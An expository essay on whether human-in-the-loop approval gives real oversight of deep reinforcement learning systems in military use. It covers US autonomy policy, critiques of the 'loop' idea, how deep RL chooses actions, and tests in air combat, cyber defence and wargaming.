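# Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Military Conflict

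## Human oversight of military AI: in, on and off the loop

Human oversight of military AI means the ways people approve, watch or limit what an automated system does in war. Officials mostly describe this oversight by a person's place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or change what it does. With a human off the loop, the system selects and carries out actions without human input or supervision at the time.

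Governments present the human in the loop as a safeguard, which assumes that the person can judge the action the system proposes. Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) puts that assumption in doubt. It trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward over time, and the network can choose an action that no human expected or can explain. If nobody can understand an action before the system takes it, a person's approval may add little protection.

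The phrase "in the loop" is much older than deep RL. In *The End of the Loop*, a long attack on the phrase, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) finds it in a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those that contained a human and those that did not. The review was written with simple machines in mind, and most of the machines still discussed in the debate, from cruise control to missile defence, do not use deep RL. A good argument about the operator of a very fast gun may therefore not apply to a system that nobody understands.

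### Weapons and advice

This debate often concerns two kinds of military software. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system recommends intelligence judgements or plans, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects.

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target, as Tan (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A semi-autonomous weapon may track targets, rank them and time its own shot, so long as an operator has picked the individual target or the specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so an operator who tells a weapon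 to search for that model has activated an autonomous weapon.

Under the directive, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human supervises it and can intervene. Operators of these "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons are on the loop, meaning that they can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Weapons with a human off the loop have already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. According to the drones' Ukrainian maker, people chose the area and AI identified the targets inside it. It is unclear whether anyone used reinforcement learning to train the drones. Developers usually train target-recognition networks on labelled images, which is a different method.

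Decision support looks safer because a person stands between the software and the act, but it can operate so fast that it can be unclear how much the person contributes. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, describes American troops using language models such as Claude and ChatGPT to help identify likely targets in the war with Iran. Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That use came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Developers use reinforcement learning in the later training of language models, but these are general-purpose assistants that nobody trained by trial and error to win battles. The report also does not establish that a model's output caused the strike. If the records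 were wrong, a person who checked the target against them would not have caught the mistake.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that the separation between weapons and advice no longer holds. It argues that software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and determines when to strike should count as a weapon system, whatever drone or missile carries out the strike. Directive 3000.09 currently excludes non-weapon systems and all cyber capabilities. On a plain reading, it would not cover a deep RL planner that offered a commander a course of action (one of several possible military plans) or an autonomous cyber weapon.

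### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, although a defence official cited it in the same NOTUS report when saying that a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or tie the judgement to the moment of firing. A commander might exercise it when choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, and then leave the weapon to run.

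The official's mistake is common. According to a November 2024 essay in the magazine Providence, Pentagon speakers repeat it at one conference after another, even though a human in the loop has never been department policy. The essay names nuclear weapons as the one exception, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end their use.

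For other weapons, the directive relies on review by senior officials, who must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Several kinds are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, the official behind the 2023 update, said when it was issued that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

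The directive requires designers to build weapons with "appropriate" technology and data that the relevant staff can see into, audit and explain, and it requires testers to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. A deep RL weapon whose makers could not explain its choices would fit poorly with the design requirement. It is hard to judge how poorly, because the word "appropriate" qualifies this requirement too, and a reviewer might accept an explanation of how the makers trained and tested the system instead of an explanation of each action.

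The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated it most recently in January 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by about 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether a new version has taken effect, so the 2023 wording remains the firmest guide to American policy at the end of 2026.

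The order worried some in Congress. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the department would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over force. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from the directive, and neither document defines it.

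Meanwhile, the organisation that would use such weapons is growing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for a new four-star command for uncrewed systems to reach its first operational capability.

### Where the loop is

DiNapoli makes four complaints about the loop. The one he develops at most length is that nobody can say where it is.

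His everyday example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process in question is driving the car, including steering it and deciding to switch the cruise control on or off, the driver is in the loop. If the process is keeping a certain speed and distance, the same driver in the same car is on the loop, because the car does the work and the driver only monitors it.

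The military example is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed "loyal wingman" that will fly alongside a piloted fighter. In 2022 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, described the pilot as "calling plays" for a formation of such aircraft. The pilot might be considered in the loop, since nothing happens without the order, or on the loop, since the wingman decides how to carry it out. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a person who gives only an initial order as out of the loop. DiNapoli then supposes that the wingman breaks off to meet a sudden threat to the piloted aircraft, which changes the pilot's position relative to the loop again. He describes the wingman's software only as AI-driven, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning shaped any of it.

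This problem predates AI. The Providence essay applies the same question to the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991 and has no learned policy (the trained rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes). A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which then finds the target with its own radar and calculates its own intercept. A human is in the loop if the loop includes the release, but not if it covers only the choice of flight path. The lawyer James Baker uses a definition so broad that it excludes no system. DiNapoli quotes him as holding that a human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy it.

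This objection is convincing against a slogan but weaker against anyone who specifies the action that needs approval. "A person must approve each target" is a clear rule, and the AMRAAM satisfies it. Such a rule cannot cover everything else the machine determines on its own between the approval and the explosion, and the machine will determine more as its software becomes more general-purpose.

DiNapoli also objects that the loop sets no standard for what the person in it must do. A person counts as in the loop whether they weigh the evidence or just press "fire" each time a red light comes on. He adds that the loop draws attention to the operator and away from the people who designed and tested the system earlier. He also thinks it gets the order wrong by starting from the machine's task and then fitting the human in. This last objection is more about emphasis than evidence, but it explains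 why he would replace the loop with a standard of meaningful human control. Meeting that standard depends on whether human involvement is informed, timely and effective, however the parties arrange it.

### What the person is there for

The lack of a standard is clear from the variety of roles that humans in the loop play. *Humans in the Loop*, a 2023 law review article by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists nine, which DiNapoli quotes in full.

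| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and situations the system handles badly |
| Resilience | Take over when the system fails, or shut it down in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Supply reasons for the decision, so that others accept it as legitimate |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people whom the decision affects |
| Accountability | Carry the liability or the blame |
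| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody did something, or represent human values |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a human in a job |
| Interface | Connect the system to its users |

DiNapoli uses the list to show that "human in the loop" is too loose a term to govern with, since it covers someone who is merely present as fully as someone who corrects mistakes. The list also gives a first answer to what approval adds. When nobody can understand the system's choice, an operator can still fill several of the roles, such as slowing the process, holding a job and taking the blame. The justificatory role is lost, however, because a person who cannot tell why the system chose an action can only report that it did.

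The corrective role is the difficult one. If an operator knows that a building has become a school and the software lacks this information, the operator can refuse a strike on it without understanding why the software chose it. But this works only when the error is visible in the action itself. If the action is a strange manoeuvre whose benefit would appear only twenty moves later, the operator may have no fact to judge it by, and so cannot tell a brilliant choice from a malfunction.

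### Too slow, too trusting, or unable to understand

Critics of human oversight often call the human a rubber stamp. They may mean any of three things, only one of which applies especially to deep RL.

A human in the loop may be too slow to provide real oversight. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects and tracks incoming rockets, artillery and mortar rounds, and shoots them down with hundreds of 20-millimetre shells. It uses conventional radar-guided automation, not deep RL. An operator certifies the target, but the window is so short that one former operator describes the job as pressing a button, near the limit of human reaction time. Some critics conclude that the operator is effectively out of the loop. Military leaders tend to conclude instead that humans should approve fewer decisions. By 2024, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, was asking whether every autonomous decision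 would always have a human in the loop, and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore."

A human overseer may trust the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence gives reason to doubt it. DiNapoli cites a 2011 argument that this bias among the crews of Patriot air-defence batteries, which predate deep RL, in effect handed control to the machine. The crews had the formal power to refuse but did not use it.

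The complaint may also be that the human cannot understand what the system proposes. This problem is easy to confuse with too little time or too much trust, because in each case an observer sees only a person approving a recommendation on a screen. Giving a C-RAM crew an hour for each rocket would solve the problem of time, and a stubborn, well-drilled Patriot crew would solve the problem of trust. But if nobody can explain the system's actions, even an expert with unlimited time and a willingness to refuse has no basis for deciding which ones to refuse.

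The complaints can reinforce one another, which is partly why people treat them as one. An operator who has no basis for judging a recommendation will probably accept it, especially if earlier ones turned out well. An observer would record that as excessive trust and might recommend more training, but training operators to be sceptical doesn't give them a basis for judging the recommendation.

It also matters who fails to understand the system. In August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The crew had accidentally transferred steering control from one station on the bridge to another and could not work out who had the helm. The Navy blamed the crew and later charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made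 such errors more likely. DiNapoli uses the case to show how an operator takes the blame for other people's design, a pattern that the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The steering system involved no machine learning. An engineer could have told the crew what it was doing, and a clearer screen might have been enough. With deep RL, the worry is that even engineers may be unable to explain what the system is doing.

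Andrew Dwyer stated this worry most fully in 2023. He argued that deep RL can produce actions whose basis cannot be adequately translated into human reasons and norms, and that putting a person in the loop therefore cannot restore human authority over those actions in conflict.

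## How deep reinforcement learning chooses actions, and where armed forces use it

Dwyer made his argument in "The unknowable conflict", a chapter of Cristiano, Broeders and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and International Conflict in Cyberspace* (2023). He was writing mainly about wargames and cyber operations, and he called the chapter speculative because few of the systems he had in mind existed. Testing his argument requires knowing roughly how deep RL chooses an action and how much of that process people write themselves.

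### Rewards, returns and values

Researchers call the learning system an agent and everything it interacts with the environment. In the standard set-up, which Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state. Its policy maps the state to an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. Often, as in war, the agent sees only part of the situation and must act on that observation and any memory it keeps of earlier ones.

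Training does not aim at the largest immediate reward. It aims at the return, which adds up the rewards still to come and gives less weight to later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, the agent ignores all later rewards. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 when it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to hurry. The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent effectively plans, which is called its horizon. In Murphy's example, an agent that acts ten times a second with a discount factor of 0.95 has a horizon of about two seconds.

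Since chance and other people affect what happens next, the agent can only work with an average. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted return from that state if the agent follows a given policy from then on. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

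Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[ V(s′) ], where V(s′) is the largest Q available in the next state s′

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and E means the average over the states that might come next. The equation reduces a long chain of consequences to one step, so an agent that has the value of every possible next state can compare its present actions without working through the whole future. Once the values are right, the best policy is to take the action with the highest Q.

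### A worked example

Suppose an agent defending a computer network detects an intruder on a server. It can isolate the server now for a reward of 4, or wait one step and watch the intruder. If it waits, it has a 0.6 chance of tracing the intruder's other footholds, which earns a reward of 10. Otherwise it earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9 per step.

Isolating the server is worth 4. Waiting earns nothing now and leads to a situation worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so it is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the agent waits. If the chance of a successful trace were 0.4, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the agent would isolate the server. The two actions are worth the same when the chance is about 0.44. Earlier states get their value from later ones in the same way. A state that always led to this choice one step later would be worth 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86.

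The agent can estimate the figure of 5.4 from repeated trials, without being given it. Suppose its estimate for waiting starts at 0, and each trial moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. A wait that succeeds has a discounted return of 9, so the estimate rises to 0.9. If the next wait fails, the estimate falls to 0.81. After thousands of trials it will hover around 5.4. The agent must also sometimes try the action that looks worse, so designers usually make some of its choices random during training. Otherwise, a few unlucky waits at the start could lead it to isolate servers every time and never learn that waiting has a higher average return.

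The people who set up the exercise have a lot of influence over the result:

| Change to the example | Value of isolating | Value of waiting | Action |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 4 | 5.4 | Wait |
| Chance of a successful trace falls to 0.4 | 4 | 3.6 | Isolate |
| Discount falls to 0.5 | 4 | 3.0 | Isolate |
| Reward for isolating rises to 6 | 6 | 5.4 | Isolate |
| A failed wait costs 5 | 4 | 3.6 | Isolate |

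The last row is probably the most realistic, since an intruder who gets another minute may do damage. If the designer forgot to include that possible damage, the agent would wait, which would be the correct choice given its numbers. The 0.6 also describes only the intruders in the training environment. If real intruders were less clumsy and the true chance was 0.4, the agent would go on waiting when it should isolate.

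A deep RL agent's behaviour follows from the reward people write, the discount they choose and the environment they build, together with the learning algorithm and some chance in training. But the designers of a large system cannot do sums like those in the table by hand, so they may not know what behaviour their choices imply until they see it.

### From a table to a neural network

The example has two actions and could fit in a small table, but real problems are too large for one. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory that commands simulated ground forces. Its input is a map image of 256 by 256 pixels and another 287 numbers. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, the number of possible images would have almost 20,000 digits,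 so no table could hold a row for each image.

Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, a large formula that takes in the state and outputs values, action probabilities or both. Training adjusts the numbers in this formula, called weights. Because the same weights are used for every state, learning about one situation changes the output in others. This lets the agent act in states it has never encountered, but it also means that nobody can look up the entry for a particular state and check where it came from.

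DeepMind used a well-known method, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), to play Atari video games. Its network estimates Q for each action, and training moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Training can be unstable because this target depends partly on the network's own estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes two remedies. The agent stores past experiences and learns from samples of them (experience replay), and a separate copy of the network, updated more slowly, supplies the targets. Other methods adjust the policy directly, often with a second output that estimates value. The Army agent's developers used two methods of this kind.

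### Self-play and search

In a game or a battle, the environment includes an opponent, and a fixed opponent soon stops being useful for practice. Self-play solves this by having the agent play against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) used self-play to train AlphaZero, which started from random moves and was given only the rules of each game.

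AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the result. The program then searches many possible continuations, favouring moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has seldom tried. It chooses a move based on how often the search visited each one. A finished game scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring its forecast closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. Improving the network improves the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from.

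AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on games generated by about 5,000 specialised chips. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Self-play suits chess unusually well because a computer can reproduce the rules of the game exactly. A combat simulator relies on estimates of how weapons, weather and enemies behave, so self-play will find strategies that win in the simulator but may not work in real combat.

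### What Dwyer gets wrong about the technology

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by self-play with tree search, much as its direct successor AlphaZero did. Dwyer mistakenly writes that it depended on Deep Q-Networks, and cites DeepMind's 2015 paper on Atari games, which was a different project. Dwyer is also mistaken in saying that Deep Q-Networks combine reinforcement learning with unsupervised learning in the form of convolutional neural networks.

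The term "convolutional" describes how a network is wired. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across every part of an image, which suits photographs, maps and Go boards. Unsupervised learning is a training method in which the system looks for structure in data without labels. Engineers can train a convolutional network with labels, without labels or with rewards. AlphaGo Zero's network was convolutional, and according to Silver and colleagues it was trained solely by reinforcement learning from self-play.

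Dwyer also makes a less obvious mistake that may matter more. He several times describes deep RL as approximating a reward. In the methods he discusses, the designers supply the reward and the network approximates the value, which is the total reward an action is likely to bring over the long run. In the worked example, the 4 and the 10 are rewards and the 5.4 is a value. Confusing the two makes the human contribution look smaller than it is, because the rewards are usually short, written down and open to debate, even when the values are obscure.

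His main argument does not depend on any of this. It requires a network whose choice depends on many learned weights that have no agreed translation into human reasons, and AlphaGo Zero fits that description as well as a DQN does. The corrections do affect what an overseer could be shown. A program that searches can list the sequences of actions it examined and how it rated them, while a plain DQN gives only a score for each action. The list gives the overseer more information, although the ratings still come from the network.

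### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

Developers can train an agent and then fix its weights, so that it stops learning before anyone uses it. Engineers call the result a frozen policy. Developers can also let the agent keep adjusting its weights in use, so that one engagement changes how it acts in the next.

Testers can run a frozen policy through a million simulated cases and know that the same policy will go into the field. If a policy keeps learning after deployment, the senior officials who review a weapon under Directive 3000.09 would be approving something that will later change. The Army's simulated commander uses a frozen policy. Dabholkar and colleagues train it first and then consider what would happen if an army deployed it.

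An agent's behavior can still vary when its weights are frozen. The Army agent's network assigns a probability to each order and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two identical situations can lead to different orders. An agent with a memory can respond differently to the same radar picture depending on what came before, and one that searches will work out new sequences of moves.

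Dwyer emphasizes what he calls recursion, the capacity of computation to keep reassessing and finding new connections. This is a fair description of training but fits a frozen policy much less well, and his chapter gives the distinction little attention. His worry about a system whose norms drift during a conflict applies most directly to agents that keep learning or that developers keep retraining. His worry that nobody can explain a given output applies to frozen policies too.

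### Air combat

Armed forces have tried deep RL mostly in simulators and on test aircraft. Air combat has attracted the most attention, perhaps because a dogfight resembles a game, with two sides, known physics and a clear winner.

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI pilots in a simulator. Heron Systems, a small company, won with an agent it had trained by deep RL. The agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. It made every flying and aiming decision itself, and it had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real pilot has.

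The trials prepared for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which moved the agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that AI agents flew it on 12 test flights in December 2022. Some fought simulated opponents beyond visual range and others practised dogfighting. In 2023 the agents flew mock fights against a real F-16 with a human pilot, and DARPA continued the tests in 2024. Edwards Air Force Base, which hosted the tests, says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other in nose-to-nose passes at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights.

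The Air Force describes the ACE agents as machine learning, and given the programme's origins, at least some were probably trained with reinforcement learning. The agents decided how to fly, and a safety pilot aboard could take over. People decided when the aircraft flew and against whom. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, says in AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that to see only the dogfighting "misses the point", because dogfighting was a hard problem that could teach testers how to test autonomous systems of any kind.

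The German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew Centaur, an agent Helsing trains with reinforcement learning, on a Gripen E fighter in May and June 2025. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in fights beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. The pilot was therefore in the loop for the shot, but not for each manoeuvre leading up to it. By the time the cue to fire appeared, the agent had already determined the aircraft's position, its speed and much of the risk it faced.

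In 2026, one set of tests on the X-62A, called Have Remy, concerned missile evasion. According to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, Lockheed Martin trained the agent by reinforcement learning over billions of simulated missions, and it flew the aircraft itself instead of advising the pilot. A human could hardly approve each turn, since the encounter may leave only fractions of a second to react. There is also less reason to ask for approval than in an attack, because the agent is choosing how to escape, not what to target. Army Recognition notes that any operational use would still depend on future policy, safety and certification rules.

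The other set, Have Heat, tested interception. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, in which AI agents used live infrared sensor data. It is unclear whether these agents were trained with reinforcement learning.

DARPA's successor to ACE, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), deals with combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. The word "reinforcements" does not necessarily mean that the agents are trained by reinforcement learning. The Debrief's *AI-controlled F-16* reports that specially equipped F-16s from VENOM, an Air Force project, will join the programme to test several agents in flight. The hope is that human pilots will eventually command teams of uncrewed aircraft, which would shift their decisions from flying and shooting to assigning tasks. The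 programme's outgoing manager told DARPA that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI".

All of these are experiments. The X-62A is a test aircraft and will remain one. In *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, Kohler describes its current refit as preparation for testing how autonomy works with combat systems and other aircraft.

### Cyber defence and attack

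The network defender in the worked example is a simplified version of something researchers have built. Dwyer describes a training "gym" for cyber operations in which red agents attack a network and blue agents defend it. Its designers, Baillie and colleagues, combine a fast, rough simulation with a slower, more faithful copy of real systems. The agents can practise quickly in the simulation and then adapt to the copy, which is closer to a working network. Nobody approves the agents' individual moves, but no outside network is at risk.

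He also mentions DeepExploit, a tool that applies deep RL to penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. An attacker could use the same techniques without permission. A person typically chooses the target and the software finds the route in, so the person may authorise an operation without knowing which machines it will pass through.

Dwyer was cautious about how soon states would use such agents. Deep RL does best with plenty of data and a stable environment, and a stealthy operation inside a foreign network has neither. A small change in that network could disrupt the agent and expose the operation. He thought the method might suit widespread, indiscriminate attacks better, since these do not rely on staying hidden. He made this judgement in 2023, so it is weak evidence of what is technically possible at the end of 2026. The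 trade-off remains, though, because an agent can act unexpectedly inside somebody else's network before its operators notice.

The pressure to remove the human is stronger in cyber defence. Isolating a server takes a moment and is usually reversible, and an intruder can act before a duty officer reads the alert. But the server may run a hospital or an air-defence radar, so the designers must account in the reward beforehand for the harm that wrongly isolating it would cause.

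### Wargames and courses of action

Deep RL comes closest to advising a commander when it is used for planning. The Army Research Laboratory has built a prototype planning agent in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Military planners have time to consider only a few courses of action before a battle, so Dabholkar and colleagues envision an assistant that recommends additional ones after playing through millions of simulated battles. The prototype directs all the friendly units in the simulation, but the intended assistant would make suggestions, and a commander would choose among them before the fighting started.

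In the TigerClaw scenario, an armoured force has to cross a dry riverbed and defeat the defenders on the other side. The agent earns 10 points for each unit that crosses and loses 10 for each that retreats. It also earns 10 for each enemy unit destroyed and loses 10 for each of its own. To encourage defence in a second scenario, the developers removed the points for crossing and kept the other rewards and penalties.

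Under this scoring, a unit that crosses the riverbed and then dies leaves the total unchanged. Any discounting of later rewards leaves the total slightly higher, because the loss comes after the gain. Losing two units to destroy three counts as a success. The reward contains no term for civilians, ammunition or the troops needed for the next battle. This scoring is reasonable in a research prototype built mainly to study how an enemy might fool it, but an officer who received a recommendation from such a system would need to know how its designers defined the reward.

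Each order is quite easy to understand. At each turn, the network orders one group, such as the tanks or the mortars, to do nothing or to attack towards one of nine areas of the map. A commander could understand every order and still not know why the sequence as a whole was a good idea.

Other American work suggests that the technology was immature in the first half of the decade. Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022) reviewed the methods for the Army Research Laboratory and concluded that they did not generalise beyond the situations met in training. They warned that an agent pursuing its optimum could cause catastrophic losses if the mission had changed unexpectedly. In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a Naval Postgraduate School dissertation, Black (2024) combined reinforcement learning for high-level decisions with ordinary scripts that carried out the details. This improved performance,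 but a more ambitious version with learned decisions at several levels of command did not in initial tests. Black's combination puts the learned part, which is the hardest to explain, at the top, where a human commander would normally be.

In RAND's *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (2024), Bunch, Hou and colleagues considered the use of reinforcement learning in operational-level command, where long processes lead to a few decisions with large consequences. They expected that people would struggle to trust a system doing work too large for them to evaluate, and advised the Pentagon to start with narrower tasks. This would limit the software, at least for a while, to tasks where a human could still judge its answers.

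Dwyer expects the influence of wargaming agents to be slower and harder to see than that of a bad order in battle. He cites a report for Britain's defence laboratory that found deep RL unsuitable for completely unseen scenarios but potentially useful for exploring new concepts and forces. If armed forces use it this way, the human decision comes years before any conflict, when officials choose which equipment to buy or which doctrine to adopt. Britain has also paid the company Improbable for a large synthetic environment to model possible conflicts, but it is unclear whether this involves deep RL.

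### Language-model agents

The planning software that armed forces can already buy often relies on language models. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists products such as Palantir's AIP and Scale AI's Donovan. Companies have promoted such tools for tasks from summarising intelligence to generating courses of action. A person makes the decision in these systems, at least formally. The American use of Claude and ChatGPT in the war with Iran shows that language models are past the experimental stage, but agents trained by deep RL to fight or command are still experimental.

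Whether a language model counts as a deep RL system is partly a matter of degree. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of a text, without any reward. In the later reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, and what the model writes next is the action. The reward may come from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. For mathematics or programming, developers can often use an automatic check that the answer is correct. Murphy also covers training over several turns, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again.

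It is most useful to ask what a system's developers rewarded. A general assistant has not been trained to win battles, so an odd suggestion from it is more likely to be an error, or something repeated from its training text, than a self-taught strategy whose brilliance people can't see. Dwyer's concern about untranslatable strategy therefore applies only weakly to such an assistant, though its network is just as hard to interpret. His argument would apply fully if a developer trained the same model through thousands of simulated campaigns and rewarded it for victory.

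Cyber operations fall between these cases. A computer can check whether an agent broke into a practice system, so developers can reward success directly and let the agent find its own methods. A language model trained this way resembles the agents in Baillie's gym, except that it can also describe in words what it is doing, though the description may not match the process that produced the action.

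The human's role can also change without any change in training. Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations in which one language-model product identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes courses of action and sends digital commands to an uncrewed vehicle. They worry that operators will use such a tool for tasks on which nobody has tested it. An officer who approves only the plan approves one of these four steps, and relies on the same software for the picture of the battlefield used to judge that plan.

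## What it means that an output cannot be known in advance

In his chapter for Cristiano and colleagues, Dwyer calls conflict that relies on deep RL "unknowable", and he uses the word for several problems. Nobody can fully trace why a network produced an output. The output has "no adequate translation" into human norms. No simulation matches a real battlefield, so nobody can be sure how a trained agent will behave on a real one. A system can have one of these problems without the others, and a person who must approve each action can cope with some of them much better than with others.

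### Four claims about an observer

Whether anyone can know an output in advance depends on who is trying, how long they have and how much computing power they can use. An engineer who has a copy of the software and an afternoon to test it can predict outputs that an operator cannot predict from a screen in ten seconds.

| Claim | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Before the system acts, the observer cannot work out which action it will take, in the time and with the computation available |
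| Opacity | Given the action, the observer cannot find out why the system chose it over the alternatives, in the time and with the computation available |
| Incommensurability | No human observer could get an adequate account of the system's reasons in human terms, however much time and computation they had |
| Unforeseeable consequences | Given the action, the observer cannot estimate what it will lead to well enough to decide whether to take it, in the time and with the computation available |

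Incommensurability differs from the others because it applies to every human observer, whatever their time or equipment. If a month of study would reveal a system's reasons, the system is only opaque. What counts as "adequate" also depends on the purpose. An account that helps an engineer fix a fault may be useless to a commander weighing civilian lives.

Unpredictable outputs can be good or bad. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) measure predictability by how well someone can anticipate what a system will do, whether its output is right or wrong.

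What the observer knows about the situation also matters. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, discusses an example from *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute. A drone maps a network of tunnels by itself. Its operators may know exactly how it responds to a fork or a dead end but not which way it will turn, because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier whom a commander sends into the tunnels, and of a simple program in which every input has one fixed output. He thinks the useful question is whether people can predict what a system will do given a particular input. With a deep RL agent, people may be unable to predict even that, because they have no easy way to tell which situations its network treats as alike.

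### Cases that pull the claims apart

If a frozen policy always gives the same action for the same input, an engineer who has the exact input can predict the action by running the network before the real system acts. The Army's simulated commander draws its orders at random, but an engineer who also copied the state of its random-number generator would get the same order. A person without such a copy could not have guessed the order. Running the copy does not reveal the reason for the order, so even the engineer may not understand it.

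The engineer needs the input to compute the network's output, and nobody can run the network on every situation it might meet. To predict several orders ahead, the engineer would also have to guess what the enemy will do between them.

A process can be fully understood and still have unpredictable outputs, as with the throw of a die. Armed forces sometimes want this unpredictability. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, mention that designers may add randomness to a system so that an enemy cannot learn to manipulate it. A commander who sends out patrols at random times cannot predict when the next one will leave, but knows why the timing is random and can judge whether that is sensible.

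An amateur playing chess against AlphaZero cannot reliably predict its moves, since anyone who could would be able to play as well as it does. The amateur can still be almost certain of losing. That confidence comes from the program's record, so it applies only to the game in which the program earned that record and only to the result that the reward measured. The Army agent's reward ignores civilians, so a general could not infer from a long run of high scores how many civilians a winning plan might kill.

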